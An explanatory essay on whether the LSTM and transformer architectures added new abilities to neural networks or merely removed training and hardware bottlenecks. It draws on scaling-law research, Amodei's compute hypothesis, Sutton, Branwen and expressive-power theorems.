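# Did LSTMs and transformers add capability or remove bottlenecks?

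## Recurrent networks, transformers and what the question asks

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and transformers are neural networks that process sequences such as text or speech. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, which was a standard tool for language work by the mid-2010s. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Most of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it or a close relative. Both designs can use information that earlier networks lost. An LSTM can keep information from a thousand steps back in its memory, and a transformer can look back at earlier steps to retrieve it.

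People disagree about whether that amounts to a new ability. Some think neural networks can learn almost anything given enough data and computing power, and that the older designs got in the way. Others think the older designs could not do what the newer ones do at any practical size, so the inventions deserve much of the credit. In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that better algorithms only remove the "artificial hindrances" of older architectures, rather than making computing power more potent. Amodei gave a qualified yes, saying, "That's a little how I think about it."

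The answer affects forecasts. If past architectures only removed obstacles, and few obstacles are left, more computing power and data may be enough from here. If they added abilities, progress may have to wait for further inventions, which nobody can schedule. Patel next asked whether something on the scale of the transformer was coming. Amodei thought it possible but expected it to speed up already rapid progress only a little. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has bet that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain over transformers as they were over LSTMs. Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and takes the remark as a retreat. That reading seems too strong, since Altman can expect a large gain from a new design without thinking that the current one has stopped improving, and in The Decoder's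 *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* he also calls it "quite misguided" to bet against further scaling.

### How a network learns to predict text

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. At each stage it multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a fixed curve. Without the curve, any stack of stages could be replaced by a single stage. The architecture specifies which quantities the network computes from which, and it is fixed before training. Training then adjusts the weights. With the same architecture but different weights, one network may translate French while another outputs noise.

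The weights usually start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A language model trains on text, which software first splits into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives the example of "serendipity" splitting into "seren" and "dipity". Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that does come next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

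The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the right token.

After each batch of text, the computer works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh text, often hundreds of thousands of times. To get the slopes, the computer starts at the loss and works backwards through the calculation, multiplying as it goes. When many stages separate a late prediction from an early word, the repeated multiplication can shrink the training signal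 to almost nothing. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates it at about six operations per weight per training token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how the weights should change. Training a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The estimate omits operations that grow with the length of the text the model reads at once, which are a small share of the total for most of the models in that paper. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. Its scaling exponent for compute measures how fast loss falls each time compute is multiplied by a given factor.

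### How each design reads a sentence

A model that has read "Maria drove the two boys to the station and then walked home by" should predict "herself" as the next word. If the first word were "Peter", the next word would be "himself". No other word in the sentence determines which is right, and "boys" suggests a wrong answer. The thirteen words the model has read are its context, meaning the earlier tokens that it can use for the prediction. Researchers have long used sentences of this kind. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network by prediction on sentences with relative clauses nested inside one another.

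A recurrent network reads the sentence one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary called its state. It computes a state at "Maria", then combines that state with "drove" to produce a new one that replaces it. It repeats this update with the same weights at every later word, and has rewritten the state twelve times by the time it reaches "by". The state is the network's only record of earlier words, so "Maria" can raise the probability of "herself" only if some trace of the name survives in it.

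Such a state can hold useful information. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network on a stream of letters. The consonants came in random order, but each one determined which vowel followed and how many times it appeared. After 200 passes, the network predicted the vowels well and the consonants badly, because their order was random. It also predicted *when* a consonant was due, which requires the state to carry something like a count. These gaps were only a few letters long, and over longer ones the gradient vanishes. If each step back halves the training signal, the correction from "herself" reaches "Maria" at about one four-thousandth of its strength, so nearby words dominate what the network learns.

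An LSTM is a recurrent network too, with the same one-word-at-a-time reading and a state of fixed size. What it adds is a protected memory cell, whose content passes from one step to the next unchanged unless a gate intervenes. A gate is a small calculation, with weights of its own, that yields a number between zero (shut) and one (open). At "Maria" the input gate opens and the cell takes up a value that marks a female subject. Over the next dozen words this gate stays nearly shut, so "boys" and "station" leave the value alone. At "by" the output gate opens and the value reaches the prediction. Nobody programs this timetable, because the gates' weights come out of training like all the others. The training signal can travel back along the cell without shrinking, and that is the point of the design. Later versions have a third gate, the forget gate, which controls how much of its old content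 the cell keeps. (Real LSTMs spread such information over many cells, so the story is tidier than anything one would find inside them.)

A transformer carries no summary along the sentence. It holds a separate list of numbers for each word, all side by side, with a marker of the word's position mixed in. Attention is the operation that lets each position draw directly on earlier positions, weighted by relevance. At "by", the network scores every word so far for its relevance to that position, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the words' numbers in those proportions. If "Maria" gets a share of 0.8, most of the blend comes from "Maria", and the twelve words in between make no difference to the length of the route. Further layers then process each position on its own, and the network repeats the whole round several times. (The 2017 model was a translation system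 that also had a part free to look in both directions. Models that predict the next token use only the backward-looking kind.)

A transformer compares each position directly with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must also keep the numbers for all the earlier words in memory.

Comparisons of these designs tend to use the same few kinds of task. Recall is retrieving or copying a particular earlier item from the context, as the sentence about Maria requires. State tracking is following a situation through a series of changes whose order matters, such as keeping track of which cup hides a ball after several swaps. In-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the context, with no change to the weights. For example, a model sees three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word,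 and supplies the French.

### From the 1980s to the hybrids

Attention is older than the transformer, and recurrence did not end with it.

- 1986 to 1990: Michael Jordan described a network with recurrent links in 1986, and Elman adapted the idea to prediction. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, showed that Elman's network could learn to recognise the strings of a small artificial grammar perfectly.
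- 1997: Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which in artificial tests bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps.
- 2014: Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent translation system, which until then had to squeeze each source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length. They called that list a "bottleneck".
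- 2017: Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. Twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors gave them a new best result in translation.
- 2023 onward: Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in late 2023, by the account of a blog post, *The Transformer Isn't Dead — Its Monopoly Is*. Mamba is a linear recurrent model, a recurrent design whose state update is linear in the state, so that the computer can combine many steps at once and training can run in parallel. Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent layers. One is Nemotron 3 Super, which the chip maker Nvidia released in 2026 and which the newsletter *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes as part Mamba-2, part transformer.

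### Four questions in place of one

"Did the new design add capability?" combines several questions that can have different answers. This section separates them below to sort the evidence, but the split is not a standard scheme in the field.

1. Could any setting of the old design's weights do the task?
2. Would training find that setting?
3. Would more compute close the gap, and at a fixed or a growing price?
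4. Could existing hardware pay that price?

Whether a suitable setting of the weights exists is a question of expressive power, the set of tasks that an architecture could perform with some setting of its weights. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle it without experiments. A recurrent network's fixed-size state holds a limited amount of information, so for any given network, some lists are too long to repeat back. A larger network can repeat those lists but will fail on longer ones. Whether recurrent networks "cannot" repeat lists of arbitrary length therefore depends on whether the network is allowed to grow with the input.

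Training can fail to find weights that would let a network solve a task. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber begin by noting that recurrent networks can "in principle" store recent events, but that the common methods for teaching them what to store "take too much time or do not work well at all". In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) tried to measure storage and ease of training separately. They compared six recurrent designs, including a plain network and the LSTM, and typically used hundreds to thousands of training runs to tune each combination of design, depth, size and task. All the designs could store about five bits of information about a task per weight. The plain network stored slightly more than the LSTM but was far harder to train. They concluded that the advantage of gated designs came almost entirely from trainability.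 Their capacity test had the networks memorise random pairings, which measures storage more than computation, and the tuning took what they call "CPU-millennia", which few people with a practical problem in 2016 could have matched.

A useful measure of whether more compute would let an older method catch up is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to match the newer one. In the simplest case, given in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. If the gain is 7 at every scale, the old design can always match the new one with seven times the compute. If the old design has a smaller scaling exponent, the gain grows with scale. Suppose, for illustration, that both designs start at the same loss, which then falls as compute to the power of −0.06 for the new design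 and −0.05 for the old. After a thousandfold increase in the new design's compute, the old one needs about 4 times as much to match it, and after a millionfold increase, about 16 times as much. If the old design's loss levels off above the new one's, no amount of compute is enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of scales to see whether the gain grows.

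Two designs with the same operation count can take very different amounts of time to run, so the count alone does not settle whether anyone could have carried out the operations. Graphics processors are fast because they do many operations in parallel, but a recurrent network has to finish one word before it starts the next. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as a main reason for dropping recurrence. Training on many sentences at once recovers some of the lost speed, but long sequences leave less memory for doing so. Different chips, or a recurrent design suited to current ones, would change this comparison.

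"Capability" has two senses. A design has a capability in principle if some setting of its weights performs the task, and in practice if an affordable training run on existing machines produces such a setting.

| Question about the old design | Answer that counts as adding capability | Answer that counts as removing a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Could any setting of its weights do the task? | No (the new design adds the capability in principle) | Yes |
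| Would training find that setting? | Not with any workable method (in practice) | Yes, with more care or more time |
| Would more compute close the gap? | Never, or at a price that grows until nobody can pay it (in practice) | Yes, at a fixed multiple |
| Could existing hardware pay the price? | No (in practice, until the hardware changes) | Yes |

The answer may differ between the LSTM and the transformer, and from task to task. It is hardest to settle when suitable weights exist but training, compute or hardware keeps them out of reach. Two people can then agree on every measurement, yet one says the new design removed a bottleneck because they mean capability in principle, while the other says it added a capability because they mean capability in practice. For a forecast, capability in practice matters more, especially how much more it would cost to get the same result with the old design.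 A company can pay a fixed multiple, but a multiple that grows with scale eventually exceeds any budget.

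## The view that new architectures remove obstacles

Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, came to this view through recurrent networks, the older kind, in which he first noticed steady gains from scale. In late 2014 he joined a speech-recognition group at the Chinese company Baidu. He told Patel that he was new enough to the field to try the simplest experiments. He added layers, trained for longer and used more data, and the results kept improving consistently. In late 2024 he told the podcaster Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he hadn't measured the gains precisely at the time. By 2017 he had seen the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota.

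Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded it and later became its chief scientist. By Amodei's account, one of the first things Sutskever told him was, "The models, they just want to learn." In other words, gradient descent will keep lowering the loss as long as the data are good, the network is large enough and nothing in the set-up obstructs training.

The remark is second-hand, but Sutskever makes a similar argument himself in an interview transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He says a large, deep network can represent a good solution, but finding that solution takes a big data set and a lot of compute. For a long time, researchers didn't know whether they could train such networks at all. He calls optimisation "a bottleneck" and credits James Martens, then a graduate student in Geoffrey Hinton's lab, with a training method, since replaced,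 that showed it could be done.

### The seven factors

Around 2017 Amodei wrote the idea down in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He showed it to a few people but still hadn't published it in August 2023, when Patel challenged him on it. Patel argued that the word "scaling" hides the role of better algorithms, since nobody would have reached Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, by scaling up LSTMs. Amodei answered by listing the seven factors he remembered from the document. When he listed them again for Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, the list was different.

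| Factor | August 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (weights) | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, and the data must also be broad |
| Length of training | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Loss function | Yes | Yes, as an objective that can keep scaling |
| Symmetries | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Numerical conditioning | Yes | Yes, filling the last two places |

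Amodei's 2023 count is approximate. He named five main factors, called them four, and could not remember the seventh, which he thought resembled conditioning. He also said there could just as well be nine factors, or five.

A symmetry is a change that should make no difference to how the network treats something. For example, a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph, so a convolutional network, the standard older design for images, applies the same weights at every position and does not have to learn to recognize cats separately in each one. An LSTM likewise applies the same weights at every time step. Amodei argues that a design that ignores the relevant symmetry either fails or wastes a great deal of effort. Conditioning is about how evenly the loss responds to changes in different weights. If a small change to one weight affects the loss a thousand times more than the same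 change to another, no single step size suits both. He gives the example of Adam, a version of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each weight, and says it works better than the plain version.

When discussing symmetries, Amodei said the LSTM handles time consistently but cannot attend over the whole context, which is a separate problem. He said recurrent networks and LSTMs "artificially close things off" by cutting the network off from the distant past, which leaves the compute with nothing to work on. This slightly overstates the limitation, because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's network carried information across a thousand steps in artificial tests, although an LSTM cannot go back for something it failed to store.

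Patel then offered his reading about obstacles, and Amodei gave his qualified yes. Amodei added that people tend not to notice an obstacle until they need to remove it. He thought the transformer had removed one, but he couldn't recall whether the transformer paper had come out when he wrote the document, so the document isn't evidence that he predicted the transformer.

Amodei's 2026 version does not include architecture. He told Patel that cleverness and new methods don't matter very much, and that he still held the 2017 hypothesis. As new support, he said that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for reaching a goal, scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. Little can be inferred from the missing entries, since he was reciting from memory both times. The 2023 version is more useful here, because in it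 he names what was wrong with the LSTM.

### Sutton and Branwen

Amodei describes his hypothesis as "basically the same" as that of Richard Sutton, a researcher known for his work on reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use computation proved most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton thinks most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so the advantage disappears. For example, he writes that the methods that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

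By general methods Sutton chiefly means search and learning, as Michael Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay. LSTMs and transformers are both learning methods, and neither has any grammar built in, so Sutton's claim gives no reason to prefer one over the other. He claims that the winning methods were general, not that any general method will solve any problem with enough compute. One could even cite him for the view that architectures add capability. If the best methods are those that make the most of available computation, then an architecture that keeps a graphics processor busy is better by his own standard than a recurrent one that leaves much of it idle.

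Sutton's view also conflicts directly with Amodei's 2023 list of what a network needs, which includes symmetries. Sutton says designers should stop building in symmetries, along with simple ideas about space and objects, because the world is too complex for such ideas. Amodei's 2026 list leaves symmetries out, which fits Sutton's view better.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes the boldest statement about LSTMs in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. GPT-3 was OpenAI's new language model, a transformer with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could do in-context learning. Branwen took this as support for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, that once someone finds an architecture that scales, larger networks trained on varied data will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour without further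 inventions. He attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, where he thinks people expected to scale each part of a mind but to have to invent the parts one by one.

Even the strong version begins with finding an architecture that scales, so it matters whether the LSTM was one. Branwen thinks it was. "Even RNNs [recurrent networks] probably would've worked," he writes, and he attributes the transformer's advantage mostly to efficiency. Large recurrent networks cost much more to train, and it is harder to spread the work across many machines. In a footnote, he adds that several papers rewrite transformers as recurrent networks or other older designs. He suggests that transformers may therefore matter because of something like easier training on current hardware, not "any inherent new capability".

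Branwen expects the design not to matter much because of what a model must learn to predict text well. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings that down to about 5, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Branwen offers these figures as illustrations. After that, the gains are tiny. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Yet those last fractions of a bit depend on nearly everything people would call understanding, such as knowing who is alive, what a freezer does and what one character knows about another. If training keeps lowering the loss, the model has to learn these things,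 whatever its architecture.

The argument works only if the loss keeps falling, and Branwen's own account of training casts doubt on his remark about recurrent networks. He says that as training goes on, the text that matters for the remaining errors lies further and further back, and LSTMs are weakest at using distant text. An LSTM would probably do well on spelling and word associations but fall behind on the last bits, which he considers the most valuable. He cites no experiment that shows otherwise, and GPT-3 isn't one, because it was a transformer.

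His second argument explains why old designs looked worse than they were, and in that respect it seems to me stronger than the first.

 

Researchers find good designs largely by trial and error, which takes compute. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen says that a form of residual network, in which each stage passes its input along beside its output, appeared as early as 1988. It worked, but at such a small scale that people forgot it until 2015. In the 2020 essay, he retells Peter Norvig's story of building a neural network with friends as a graduate student around 1981. They ran it on a real problem for a night and a day, and gave up when it didn't converge. Branwen estimates that a 2020 graphics processor would have done all that arithmetic in under a thousandth of a second. After so little testing, Norvig's group could easily have concluded that the design was incapable.

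### What the view predicts

If new architectures mostly remove obstacles, very different designs should produce similar results once those obstacles are gone and each design has enough data and compute. Branwen thinks this happened with image generators. Many people believed that one family of them, generative adversarial networks, could not be trained on more than a few million images, but one such network, BigGAN, trained on 300 million without difficulty. He asks how algorithms can be so important when such different designs all work well given enough graphics processors. It's a fair question, but he doesn't compare how much compute each design needs to reach the same result.

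The view also implies that most changes to a design that already works will bring small gains, equivalent to about the same multiple of compute at every scale, because few obstacles remain. Large gains should be rare, and each should come from fixing a particular fault. Repairing only that fault in an old design should then close most of its performance gap with newer ones. The LSTM, a recurrent network with its memory repaired, fits this pattern, as does the translation system to which Bahdanau and colleagues added attention. Amodei gave Fridman an example from numerical stability. Models sometimes seemed to level off, then improved again once his colleagues found "the right unblocker", though he didn't say which models or how large the effect was.

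Amodei made a concession earlier in the 2023 interview that is hard to square with the second of these predictions. When Patel asked what would explain scaling stalling short of human level, Amodei mentioned a shortage of data or compute, a loss function that gives too little weight to rare but important tokens, and architecture. With an LSTM or another recurrent network, he said, "the slope would be different". He added that such a network might still reach human level, but that some things are "very hard to represent" for a model that can't attend far into the past.

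A different slope means a different scaling exponent, so the LSTM's disadvantage would grow with scale. Amodei can still call the LSTM's limit a hindrance, but in practice the transformer would then have added a capability.

### Can anything count against it?

Almost any improvement can be described as removing an obstacle if the obstacle is named afterwards. A network without attention can be called "blocked" from the distant past, but any missing ability could be described the same way. Amodei's remark that people notice a blockage only when they need to clear it adds to the problem, because the view then fits either outcome. If progress continues, nothing was in the way, and if it stalls until a new design restarts it, the design removed an obstacle. Glenn Lockwood makes a related complaint about scaling laws in his notes on a 2026 essay by Amodei, which describes a smooth rise in AI's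 abilities behind the public's changing moods. Lockwood compares this to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law, the old trend in computer chips, so that it still appears to hold.

Branwen would answer that the scaling view could have been proved wrong. He told Patel that GPT-3 was the crucial test. If scaling were bogus, a model that much larger should have been unimpressive, and it wasn't. In a May 2022 follow-up, he reported that the curves had still not bent. These results test whether more compute helps, but they don't test the claim about architecture. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both transformers, so someone who thinks the transformer added a new ability would have expected the same result.

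A better reply is to name the obstacle first and measure it separately from the final score. For the LSTM, one can measure how much its predictions improve with more of the earlier text, and at what distance the improvement stops. Suppose it stops after a few hundred tokens while a transformer's continues. The obstacle view then implies that a recurrent network with that fault repaired should close most of the gap, and that any remaining gap should be a fixed multiple of compute. If the repaired network still falls further behind with every increase in scale, or if the only repair that works is adding attention, calling the difference an obstacle explains very little.

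## The view that new architectures add abilities

The case that new architectures add abilities rests on three independent arguments. First, some designs cannot do certain tasks, whatever their weights. Second, some can do them only with resources that keep growing until the amount needed is impractical. Third, every design has built-in assumptions that affect what it learns from limited data, so a network may never learn a solution that it could in theory represent.

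### Tasks that a design cannot do

Tracking a ball under one of five cups as pairs of cups are swapped takes very little knowledge. There are ten possible swaps, so a table with fifty entries gives the ball's next position for every current position and swap. A recurrent network can keep the position in its state and apply the table at each step, however many swaps there are.

A transformer carries no state and sends the whole list through a fixed number of layers, regardless of the list's length. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a circuit with a fixed number of stages can do anything such a transformer can, provided the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the input. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no such circuit of reasonable size can track swaps of five objects through arbitrarily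 long lists. If they are right, no setting of a given transformer's weights will let it play the cup game correctly on every list.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, extended the result to a family of linear recurrent models that includes Mamba. They also trained networks on a close relative of the cup game. A simple recurrent network learned it with one layer, while the transformers and Mamba-style models did not learn it with any fixed number of layers. The same problem arises in computer code that swaps the values of variables, stories where people trade coins, and chess notation that gives only the start and end squares of each move.

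The older design has the ability in this example, so the example counts against the claim that the transformer added abilities. The transformer did gain recall, which a recurrent network's fixed-size state limits, and that limit holds without any unproved assumption. The impossibility argument therefore supports the claim that architectures differ in ability, but it implies that the transformer gained one ability and lost another. It gives much less support to the claim that the LSTM added abilities, because a plain recurrent network can already play the cup game, and Collins and colleagues traced the LSTM's advantage almost entirely to easier training.

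These results also concern the worst case. Michael Hahn's earlier paper, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that attention cannot handle certain repeating or nested patterns unless the number of layers or attention units grows with the input. Since transformers do well on language anyway, Hahn suggested that a model can approximate natural language without that ability. A failure that appears only after hundreds of swaps may have very little effect on a language model's performance.

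### When "cheaper" stops being the right word

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, through better algorithms or data. This definition treats every new architecture as a reduction in compute, so it can't be used to ask whether one added an ability. According to the practical argument, this treatment is odd because the size of the reduction depends on how much compute is used for training.

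Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grew from about 8 to 29 within the range they trained. They extrapolated it to about 350 at the scale of 2023's models. If the gain were 350 for every training run, a run that costs $100,000 with a transformer would cost $35 million with an LSTM, which a large company could pay, but a billion-dollar run would cost $350 billion. Describing the transformer as merely cheaper is therefore fair for small models but misleading for the largest. If some abilities appear only in the largest models, the LSTM lacks them in practice. However, the figure of 350 is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million weights.

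Gundlach's team found that the other changes they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. They infer that progress comes in rare jumps, and that future progress may depend on "fundamentally new architectures" more than on refining the present ones. That is a lot to infer from a single architectural transition. Their results also give some support to the opposing view. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, then much of what looks like a steady stream of better algorithms comes from running one invention with more compute. They estimate that the efficiency of leading models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but that the same series of models shows no yearly improvement when measured against ordinary transformers.

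An advantage that grows with scale also makes an invention harder to miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even an awful first attempt would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, so somebody would soon notice. Gundlach and colleagues add that a design could do worse than its rivals in small tests and overtake them only at scale. Both points suggest that people with a lot of compute will find the next architecture sooner, even if it adds a new ability.

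### Byrnes on the one large change

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) treats the transformer as the one large change to the core learning algorithm. Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, was trying to work out why people believe that training becomes several times more efficient every year. He takes most of his figures from Gundlach's team, so his account isn't independent of theirs.

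He says the transformer made "a huge difference", and that everything since 2018 in the same category has probably given less than a tenfold gain. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, gave a factor of two or three. Five smaller changes together gave less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for tricks that Gundlach's team did not test. These multiply to about nine, or roughly 30 percent a year. He also mentions a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, but regards it as fixing a mistake in the settings.

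He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some techniques made long contexts affordable, which he thinks is very important but cannot quantify. Engineering for particular chips saves a lot of money, but the savings are limited because nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip. Better data helped too. Some changes, such as training models to reason at length, can't be measured as efficiency gains.

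Byrnes then tries to explain why others report much faster progress. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Byrnes argues that if transformers were *N* times more efficient than LSTMs at 2018's scale and 10*N* times at 2025's, Epoch's method would still yield a tenfold algorithmic improvement even if nobody had changed the algorithm in between. Amodei had guessed at an improvement of about fourfold a year, which Byrnes reads as implying at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that this estimate counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and its use of them drops from 60 to 40 percent of their peak speed, engineers may bring it back to 60. Someone could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the larger chip count already includes it. A commenter objected that Amodei was estimating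 the current rate, not the rate over the whole period. Byrnes doubted that progress had sped up so much, because the easy improvements should have come first.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs about $73, a 600-fold drop. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, the learning algorithm 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the check shows only that his account is possible. Another commenter listed fifteen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested, one of them supposedly worth a factor of 2. In the revised version, Byrnes raised his own estimate from a range of 3 to 5 up to 10.

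He cares about this because of an older dispute over whether researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, or leave thousands of person-years of improvements undiscovered. He thinks the history of language models mildly favours the first answer, but he makes an exception for changes of paradigm, and expects one after language models. So he thinks progress can depend on a rare new idea, but he always describes the transformer as *more efficient* than the LSTM and never says it can do something an LSTM can't. His post supports the view that big architectural gains are rare, and leaves open whether they are gains in ability. He also says he is "not remotely an expert" and has never trained a language model.

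### What a design assumes

Suppose a network must learn a rule that gives a yes or no for any combination of twenty yes-or-no facts. There are about a million combinations. If the training data cover half of them, 2<sup>524,288</sup> different rules fit every example and differ only on the combinations the network has not seen. Since all these rules fit the data equally well, the training method and the architecture determine which one the network learns.

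The symmetries on Amodei's 2023 list work this way. Because a recurrent network shares its weights across positions, what it learns about "Maria" as the first word also applies when the name comes second. The assumption that positions work alike comes from the designer, not the training data. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an architecture should be able to represent as many naturally occurring problems as possible, provided people can still train it at scale, and that training can be trusted to find the right solution. This departs from the traditional advice that a network able to represent more needs tighter restrictions, or it will fit the examples and get everything else wrong. The paper cites work suggesting that deep learning already favours simple solutions, and it appeals to Sutton. Merrill and Sabharwal,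 theorists of expressive power who both worked on the paper, thus hold a strong form of the impossibility argument while sharing much of the other camp's faith in general methods.

### The reply that a big enough network can represent anything

The obvious reply to all three arguments is the universal approximation theorem. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. This is easy to see for a task with finitely many inputs, because the network can give each input its own unit and store the answer there.

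The reply is correct that a suitable network exists. Real inputs have a maximum length, and for any maximum, some network gets every case right. The impossibility results apply to a network whose size stays fixed as its input grows. Merrill and colleagues addressed a version of the reply in the 2024 paper. Earlier work had claimed that linear recurrent models could imitate any recurrent network, but that claim assumed infinitely many layers.

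A list of twenty swaps can take 10<sup>20</sup> forms, so a network that stores each answer separately needs 10<sup>20</sup> units, while the step-by-step rule needs fifty entries. The network would also have to be trained on each list to learn its answer. The largest Olmo Hybrid run used about six trillion tokens, and even if each token were a complete list, they would cover fewer than one list in ten million. Storing every answer is the worst case, however. A transformer can in principle combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and one more each time the list doubles, so the network still has to grow, but not by much.

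In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues model language as a huge number of small tasks, a few of them common and most of them rare. A compact part of the network can learn a task if the architecture can express it. Otherwise, the network may still learn a large table that covers the common cases, but this takes more examples. The version of the model in which such tasks need more data fitted their measurements better than the version in which the network never learns them, though they warn that more precise measurements could change that.

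In the paper's model, a design that can express more tasks reaches the same loss with less data, but the scaling exponent stays the same. A difference that a theorem describes as possible versus impossible therefore appears in training as a roughly fixed reduction in the data needed. This supports the obstacle view more than one would expect from a paper about expressive power. So the universal-approximation reply is strong for common, short cases, where a lookup table is good enough, but weak for long or rare ones that the training data don't cover.

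### What the view predicts

If architectures add abilities, the differences that theorists prove should appear in trained models, including those trained on ordinary text. The small experiments with swaps matched this prediction, but the evidence from language models is less clear. Merrill and colleagues removed the feature that, according to the theory, lets their recurrent layers follow swaps, and the models scaled about as well as before. They call this a potential disagreement with the theory, though even the reduced layers may have an advantage that nobody has yet proved.

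The view also predicts that the gap between old and new designs widens with compute, and that even a well-trained old design lacks some abilities completely instead of just scoring lower. The second prediction is hard to check because it is hard to know whether an old design has been trained well. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers properly, and that LSTMs might need as much effort. Until someone makes that effort, an ability missing from an LSTM could be due to poor settings.

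### Where the two views part

The two sides can accept the same theorems and still disagree about whether any setting of the old design's weights could do the task. Their answers depend on whether they let the network grow with its input and, if they do, on how fast it has to grow.

Both sides agree that plain recurrent networks trained badly over long gaps. People who hold the obstacle view see this as a fault in the training. Those who think the architecture added an ability reply that weights are of no use if no training method can find them. Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. If a better training method had let the plain network learn the same tasks with its architecture unchanged, the LSTM was one way around an obstacle. The architecture deserves the credit if every successful fix involved something like a protected memory.

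The two views differ on how much more compute an older architecture would need to close the gap with a newer one. The obstacle view, in its usual form, implies a fixed multiple, while the ability view implies a multiple that keeps growing. Amodei's remark about the LSTM's slope puts him closer to the ability view on this question.

Both sides accept that transformers suit graphics processors better than LSTMs do. A defender of the ability view can answer Branwen's point about efficiency by saying that researchers had to train on the chips that existed. A recurrent design that ran as well as transformers on those chips would help separate the two explanations, because hardware could not explain any abilities it still lacked.

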